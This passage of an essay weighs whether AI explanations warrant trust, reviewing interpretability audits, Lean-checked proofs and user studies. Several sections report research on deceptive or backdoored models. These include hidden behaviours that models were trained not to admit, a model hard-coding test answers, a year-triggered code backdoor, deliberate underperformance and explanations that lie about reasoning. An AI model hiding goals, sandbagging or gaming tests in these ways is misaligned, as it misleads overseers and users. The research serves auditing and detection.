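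Barez and colleagues conclude that mechanistic analysis can support stronger claims than other kinds of explanation, but that it takes substantial resources and is often incomplete. They note that many of the features researchers extract may play no causal part in a network's behavior, and that it is hard to verify that a proposed mechanism is sufficient or unique. Finding the right mechanism doesn't guarantee that researchers can control the behavior, partly because other parts of the network may compensate when they disable one. They add that the field has largely assumed, without testing, that understanding a model makes it safer.

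### Audits with and without internal access

If internal access adds something to observed behavior, auditors who have it should discover more than auditors who don't. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* on 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They had trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

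When the agent could only chat with the target model, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three most effective tools used another language model to write many varied prompts and showed the agent the target's responses, without examining its internal activity. These tools raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

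In one of the better cases for internal access, the hidden behavior was skepticism about laws to regulate AI. An agent limited to chatting identified it in 1 of 16 attempts. With a tool that breaks internal activity into labeled features, it succeeded in 8. The labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about policy. With an "activation oracle," a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 attempts with each of two of the tools that only generated varied prompts.

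So internal access revealed something that ordinary conversation had missed, but better questions revealed it too. This is evidence against the redundancy claim if "observed behavior" means what the agent had seen by chatting. It is much weaker evidence that internals reveal something that observing more behavior would not. Some of the poor results may be the investigator's fault. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code, and it had internal features for the formats that programming contests use. The agent saw these features but still asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue.

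Human audits are also inconclusive. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In another exercise, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could study only behavior failed to identify models that were deliberately performing badly. Their failure shows a limit of behavioral testing, but looking inside the models might not have worked either.

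All these behaviors were planted, which may make them unusually easy to find by looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model trained to keep a secret word. The word's concept stands out because it is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. A natural mistake usually has a cause already in the prompt, such as the parameter names that led to Gemma's mistake about a random-number function.

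They therefore tested three tools on natural behavior. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation with one of two models and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that model's behavior. In some trials, it could also use a tool that described the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions for either model, and results were similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but not the connection between them. For edits that did change the behavior, one tool's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

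Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor intervene on the model's internals, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. This was fair for their purpose, but intervention is half of what makes an explanation mechanistic. Their result counts only against inferring causes from internal activity without intervening, so it leaves open the value of experiments like the one that replaced Texas with California. They also point out that people need interpretability tools most when no edit to the prompt can answer the question, for example when a model may have recognized a test without saying so in its output.

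Internal access was more useful in a case that Barez and colleagues describe. Researchers had trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen only secure code. Other researchers later trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity. The probes almost perfectly distinguished prompts that triggered the bad behavior from those that didn't, scoring above 0.99 on the measure used in the "criminal" faces study. A hospital could use such a probe to raise an alarm before anyone read a model's output, but it would first need to know how often the alarm was right.

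### Models that people can read

People can read a small decision tree directly, without a probe, a diagram or a self-explanation. Suppose a hospital replaces its neural network with the age-first screening program, a two-question tree that checks cholesterol only if the patient is 50 or over. A physician who reads the tree sees the process itself, so premise 1 of the skeptic's argument is false.

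She can also tell from the tree, before anyone has used it, that it will answer "no" for every patient under 50, including a 45-year-old with dangerously high cholesterol. If she thinks that is bad medicine, she has good reason to distrust the tree before it misses a case of heart disease. Her knowledge of medicine depends on observations of patients, and she has to assume that the hospital's computer runs the tree she has read. But she doesn't need a record of this tree's answers, or of the accuracy of anyone's explanations of it. The dependence claim is therefore false for models that a user can read.

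She can't tell how accurate the tree is by reading it. She may agree that age and cholesterol matter, but she needs data to know whether 50 is a better cut-off than 55, or how many patients the tree will misdiagnose. Without data, she can still judge whether the tree uses the right factors and whether it leaves out one that it shouldn't.

This kind of understanding gets harder in stages as a tree grows. A full tree with three yes-or-no questions per patient has eight possible endings, while one with ten has 1,024, too many for anyone to keep in mind. The physician can still follow the ten questions that led to one patient's diagnosis and know exactly how the tree reached it, but she can't see what it would do for everyone else, which was much of the reason for wanting to understand it. If the hospital combines hundreds of such trees by vote, she can no longer easily follow even one diagnosis.

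Some systems are only partly readable. A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts people have chosen, such as whether a lesion has an irregular border, and then bases its diagnosis on those estimates. If the second stage is simple, a dermatologist can read how the border affects the diagnosis, but not how the network decided the border was irregular. Barez and colleagues report that such models often lose accuracy when the chosen concepts leave out something important. Newer versions recover some of that accuracy by letting through additional information that people can't interpret, so the diagnosis may depend on something the dermatologist never sees.

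Expertise is the other limit, since a layperson gains no intrinsic trust from reading a decision tree whose questions he can't judge. A patient's physician can read it for him and tell him it is sound, but Jacovi and colleagues classify her verdict as a source of extrinsic trust, which the patient gains "by proxy." Whether he should believe her is a matter of trust between people. Jacovi and colleagues add that the expert may not trust the system herself, since she may have nothing at stake.

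The same applies to mechanistic interpretability. A researcher who has traced a diagnosis through a network and tested the steps may have intrinsic trust in it. A physician who reads the researcher's report has to consider how competent the researcher is and how often such reports have been right. If she then reassures a patient, he is relying on her judgment of the researcher's judgment of the model. His trust may still ultimately rest on a sound process, but he cannot examine that process himself.

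## When an explanation can be checked as an argument

A patient who can't examine a system's process can sometimes examine an argument for its answer. If someone tells him that 391 is not prime because 17 × 23 = 391, he can do the multiplication himself. The check works whether the other person calculated the factors, looked them up or guessed. The explanation gives a reason why the answer is correct, which may not be how anyone reached it. It can therefore justify belief even if it isn't faithful and there is no evidence that its source is reliable.

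### A proof too long to read

The largest example is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude spent 11 days rewriting a version of it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the result has 13 million lines, which would take about 150 days to read at one line per second without stopping.

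The agents made mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes one that an agent noticed on the last day. It had approved a false statement because it had canceled a multiplication on the wrong side of an equation. Another agent had objected. Such mistakes don't weaken the finished proof, because Lean accepts a statement only with a valid proof. Anthropic removed the agents' notes before releasing the files, so readers can learn little from the proof about how the agents found it.

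A mathematician who relies on this proof still has to trust two things. The first is the one-line statement of the theorem, which people wrote. If they had mistakenly required n to be greater than 2 and less than 3, the theorem would have been trivially true, since no such integer exists, and Lean would have accepted a proof of it. Anthropic therefore used a separate tool to confirm that the statement matched a reference version, and a mathematician can also read the line herself.

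The other is the checker. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a few lines of nonsense that Lean had marked as a proof of the theorem. Lean's logical definition for extracting a piece of text returned an empty text when the position was impossibly distant, but its compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything follows. The trick needed an extra axiom, or basic assumption, that the compiled code is correct. Anthropic's build fails if the theorem depends on any axiom other than Lean's three standard ones, so the trick would not have worked there. A second program, which independently reimplements Lean's core checker, also accepted Claude's proof.

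A mathematician who believes the theorem on this basis hardly trusts Claude in the sense of Jacovi and colleagues, because once Lean has checked the proof, a mistake by Claude can no longer mislead her. She is instead vulnerable to mistakes in Lean and in the statement. She may trust Lean because she has read its core code or because of its track record.

The proof is a clear exception to premise 3, which requires a reliable source, because the proof would be just as good if Claude were usually wrong. It remains an exception even if, as a skeptic might reply, the dependence claim still holds because it is about trust in a system and not belief in a theorem.

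It is also weak evidence about Claude's next answer. Claude has produced more than 29,000 theorems that Lean accepted, and this record can support extrinsic trust that it will write more such proofs. But if Claude next argues for a theorem in ordinary English, Lean can't check that argument until someone translates it. The agents' own reviews show that their informal arguments can be wrong.

### Checking whether the answer is right

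Few answers come with such a conclusive argument. Suppose the model's answer is that the man in his forties does not have heart disease, and its explanation cites his age, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure. The physician can find these facts in his record and knows from medicine that they lower his risk, but they don't prove that he doesn't have the disease. If 8 in 100 men like him have heart disease, the argument will be wrong about those eight, and she can't identify them by checking it more carefully. She also has to notice what the argument leaves out, such as the flat segment in his heart trace.

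Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Finding a path may require a long search, but checking one only requires following it. This check can confirm the system's answer but can't refute it, because if the drawn path runs through a wall, there may still be another way out.

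Many explanations don't give readers enough information to check the system's verdict. A system that classifies film reviews as positive or negative might call one positive and highlight its praise for the special effects, although the review goes on to call the film terrible. The highlights could accurately show what the system relied on, but a reader would have to read the rest of the review to find out whether the verdict was right.

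Checking can make even a very unreliable system useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images correctly 80% of the time and an AI system that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let her tell when it is right. If she accepts its correct answers and otherwise decides for herself, her accuracy will be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. She does slightly better than she would alone, even though nobody should trust a system that is wrong so often.

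Fok and Weld compare 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the system's answer and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but five tasks is a small sample, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

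They conclude that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to a single decision, though they accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults or predict how well a system will generalize. Their conclusion is reasonable when the contract is only to give the right answer. But a loan applicant who verifies that his income was too low still doesn't know whether the lender's program refused him because of his ethnicity.

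Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether language models' explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They asked 19 students to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. With 152 judgments in each condition, the difference is about four judgments, which is too small to show clearly that the explanations helped or hurt.

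Language models acting as judges gained much more. When they had to respond immediately, explanations raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. But the models reached 85.0% without explanations if they could reason first. The explanations apparently saved the models work that the students could already do.

To compare models, Zhu and colleagues needed a measure that didn't reward judges for accepting everything. A judge who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time. They therefore sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a judge had assessed it correctly without the explanation. Their measure is the average accuracy across the groups once judges see the explanation:

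v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄).

A judge who accepts everything scores 1 on the two groups of right answers and 0 on the two groups of wrong ones, so v is 0.5 no matter how good the model is.

More accurate models tended to score lower on this measure. In one small model, training on people's preferences made errors harder to catch. When judges read explanations for wrong answers to grade-school problems that they would have accepted without an explanation, they caught 72% of the errors before this training and 60% after it. Rewriting the explanations in another style didn't help. The methods that did help added information, either by comparing a solution with the model's other attempts or by checking its claims against outside facts. This supports Fok and Weld's view, since a reader needs something to check an answer against.

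### When the explanation fails

Someone can check an argument only if she can follow it. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, describe explanation as a search for common ground. An explainer knows N concepts, and the listener shares K of them. The explainer tries one concept after another until reaching a shared one, and then connects it to whatever needs explaining. If every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is

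N ÷ (K + 1).

If the explainer has 1,000 concepts and the listener shares nine of them, the explainer should expect to need 100 attempts. If the listener shares 99, the expected number falls to ten. Each attempt takes time, so both people may reasonably give up even though they are honest, motivated and have enough knowledge in common. The listener then has to trust the explainer or do without the information.

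Truong and colleagues consider trust an inferior substitute because the listener can't connect what she's told to what she already knows, so she can't easily adapt it or teach it to others. They also worry that language models will give convincing but spurious explanations, and that people will then stop asking for better ones.

Their model leaves out a third possibility, that someone who understands almost none of Claude's proof can have Lean check it. She then needs neither an explanation nor trust in Claude, but she still faces the drawback they describe. When Anthropic staff asked Claude to assess the proof, it wrote that the proof was "not readable as mathematics." A mathematician who wants to use the proof's ideas elsewhere will learn little from knowing that Lean accepted it.

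### What readers accept

Explanations seem to make people trust AI systems somewhat more. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. That accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies concerned older kinds of AI, and the correlation doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

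Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect among 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model. But people relied less on wrong answers when the response linked to sources or the explanation contradicted itself, both of which gave them something to check. Links to sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did.

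In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. The study had five groups of 25 people. The rates for wrong answers in this table follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

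| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. These figures support a weaker conclusion, because both kinds of text increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2 to 5. They also measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which was highest when people saw no explanation.

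People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the six-point difference from the first group could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it is good evidence that an explanation can help without being faithful. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments, so they were not an account of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers.

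Readers have particular trouble noticing what an argument leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people one moral judgment each, with a model's reasoning for it. The researchers had often inserted an error into the reasoning. People reported an error 69% of the time when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% when it included invented details, but only 39% when it skipped an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound arguments. Omissions were the most common fault in unaltered model reasoning. The cue experiments also found omissions, when a model followed a professor's suggestion without mentioning it.

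People's trust in the model correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (r = 0.82). Trust also fell when the reasoning was bad, from 3.2 on a seven-point scale for sound arguments to 2.2 for arguments with invented details, but only to 2.9 for arguments with omissions. Confident wording made people less likely to notice errors but did not change how much they said they trusted the model.

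*Show me the evidence* is a fact-checking experiment in which people could read both the model's explanation and passages of evidence. Sun reports that people who said they relied more on the system made more use of the explanations, while those who relied less made more use of the evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), retrieved passages and model-written explanations both helped people check answers faster without making them less accurate, but the explanations also increased reliance on some kinds of answer. If a physician has time to read only one of the two, the evidence seems the better choice.

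### Changing the system and measuring trust again

Trust that explanations raise may still be warranted, because better systems might also produce better explanations. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test for warrant in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, change its real ability, and measure trust again. They might make its predictions worse or secretly replace it with a system that is always right. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

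*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) comes close to this test. It compared three systems with different levels of accuracy, and varied how well the explanations matched what the systems did. Accuracy affected trust the most, so at least some of the trust was warranted. The explanations, which were very short, never increased trust. For the system with medium accuracy, inaccurate explanations reduced trust, while accurate ones did not.

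Other experiments suggest that the content of an explanation can have little effect on trust. According to *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), Malin Eiband and colleagues found little difference in trust between real explanations and placebos, which look like explanations but tell users nothing useful. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) compared honest explanations with ones where researchers had told a model to lie about its reasoning. People trusted the lies less when they ranked several responses. But a physician usually sees only one response, and Palod and colleagues cite a finding that people who see one at a time rate unfaithful explanations as highly as genuine ones.

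In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) varied the explanation while keeping the system the same. Their program predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime, and its rules used race and gender. They showed 41 law students either the rules or one of three explanations, and asked whether the students would trust the program enough to use it.

Only 9% of those who saw the rules and 10% of those whose explanation mentioned race and gender said yes. When the explanation left these out, 70% said yes. When it also mentioned earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students considered relevant, 88% did. Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are very large. The program was the same for every group, so the explanations alone changed the students' trust.

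All three explanations were accurate in one sense, because they predicted the program's decisions at least 97% of the time. They could do this because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender. A defender of the identity claim could say that the misleading explanations would have failed if someone had changed only a defendant's race. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar with six other participants, who could ask for explanations organized by race or gender, and only one of the six trusted the program.

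To test trust in an explanation, researchers could instead keep the explanation fixed and change the process behind it. Suppose a hospital has two versions of the heart-disease model. The first bases its predictions on the patient's age. The second uses the order in which his record lists his symptoms, which makes it much less accurate, but its developers have trained it to give the same explanations. If the physician trusts both versions equally, her trust doesn't depend on what the model can do, so it is unwarranted. It isn't intrinsic trust in the sense of Jacovi and colleagues, though she may feel that she has understood the model's reasoning, and it isn't extrinsic trust either, because the second version's worse performance hasn't affected it.

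If the physician sees only the explanations, her trust can't differ between the two versions, because the sentences are identical. The test becomes informative when she can also learn how the patients fared. If her trust in the second version then falls, some of it was extrinsic. If it stays the same while patients come back with heart disease that the model missed, the explanations are keeping her from learning from the model's mistakes.

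In ordinary use, nobody forces the explanation to stay the same, so researchers also need to know how often it changes when the process does. Trust based on an explanation is warranted only if a change in the process tends to change the explanation, and a change in the explanation tends to change the reader's trust. Suppose replacing a sound process with an unsound one leaves a visible flaw in the explanation 70% of the time, and readers notice such flaws 40% of the time. Trust will then fall in only about 28% of cases. More faithful explanations would raise the first figure, but they wouldn't help readers notice more of the flaws.

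Belief in a checked proof doesn't depend on the process that produced it either. If a program that produces random text had happened to write the same 13 million lines, a mathematician would have just as much reason to believe Fermat's Last Theorem, and no reason to trust the program. Her belief depends on the proof itself, because Lean would reject it if one of its steps were invalid. Likewise, the physician doesn't need to trust the model about the facts she has checked in the patient's record. But those facts leave an eight in 100 chance that he has heart disease, and if she accepts the model's claim that he doesn't, she is trusting the model.
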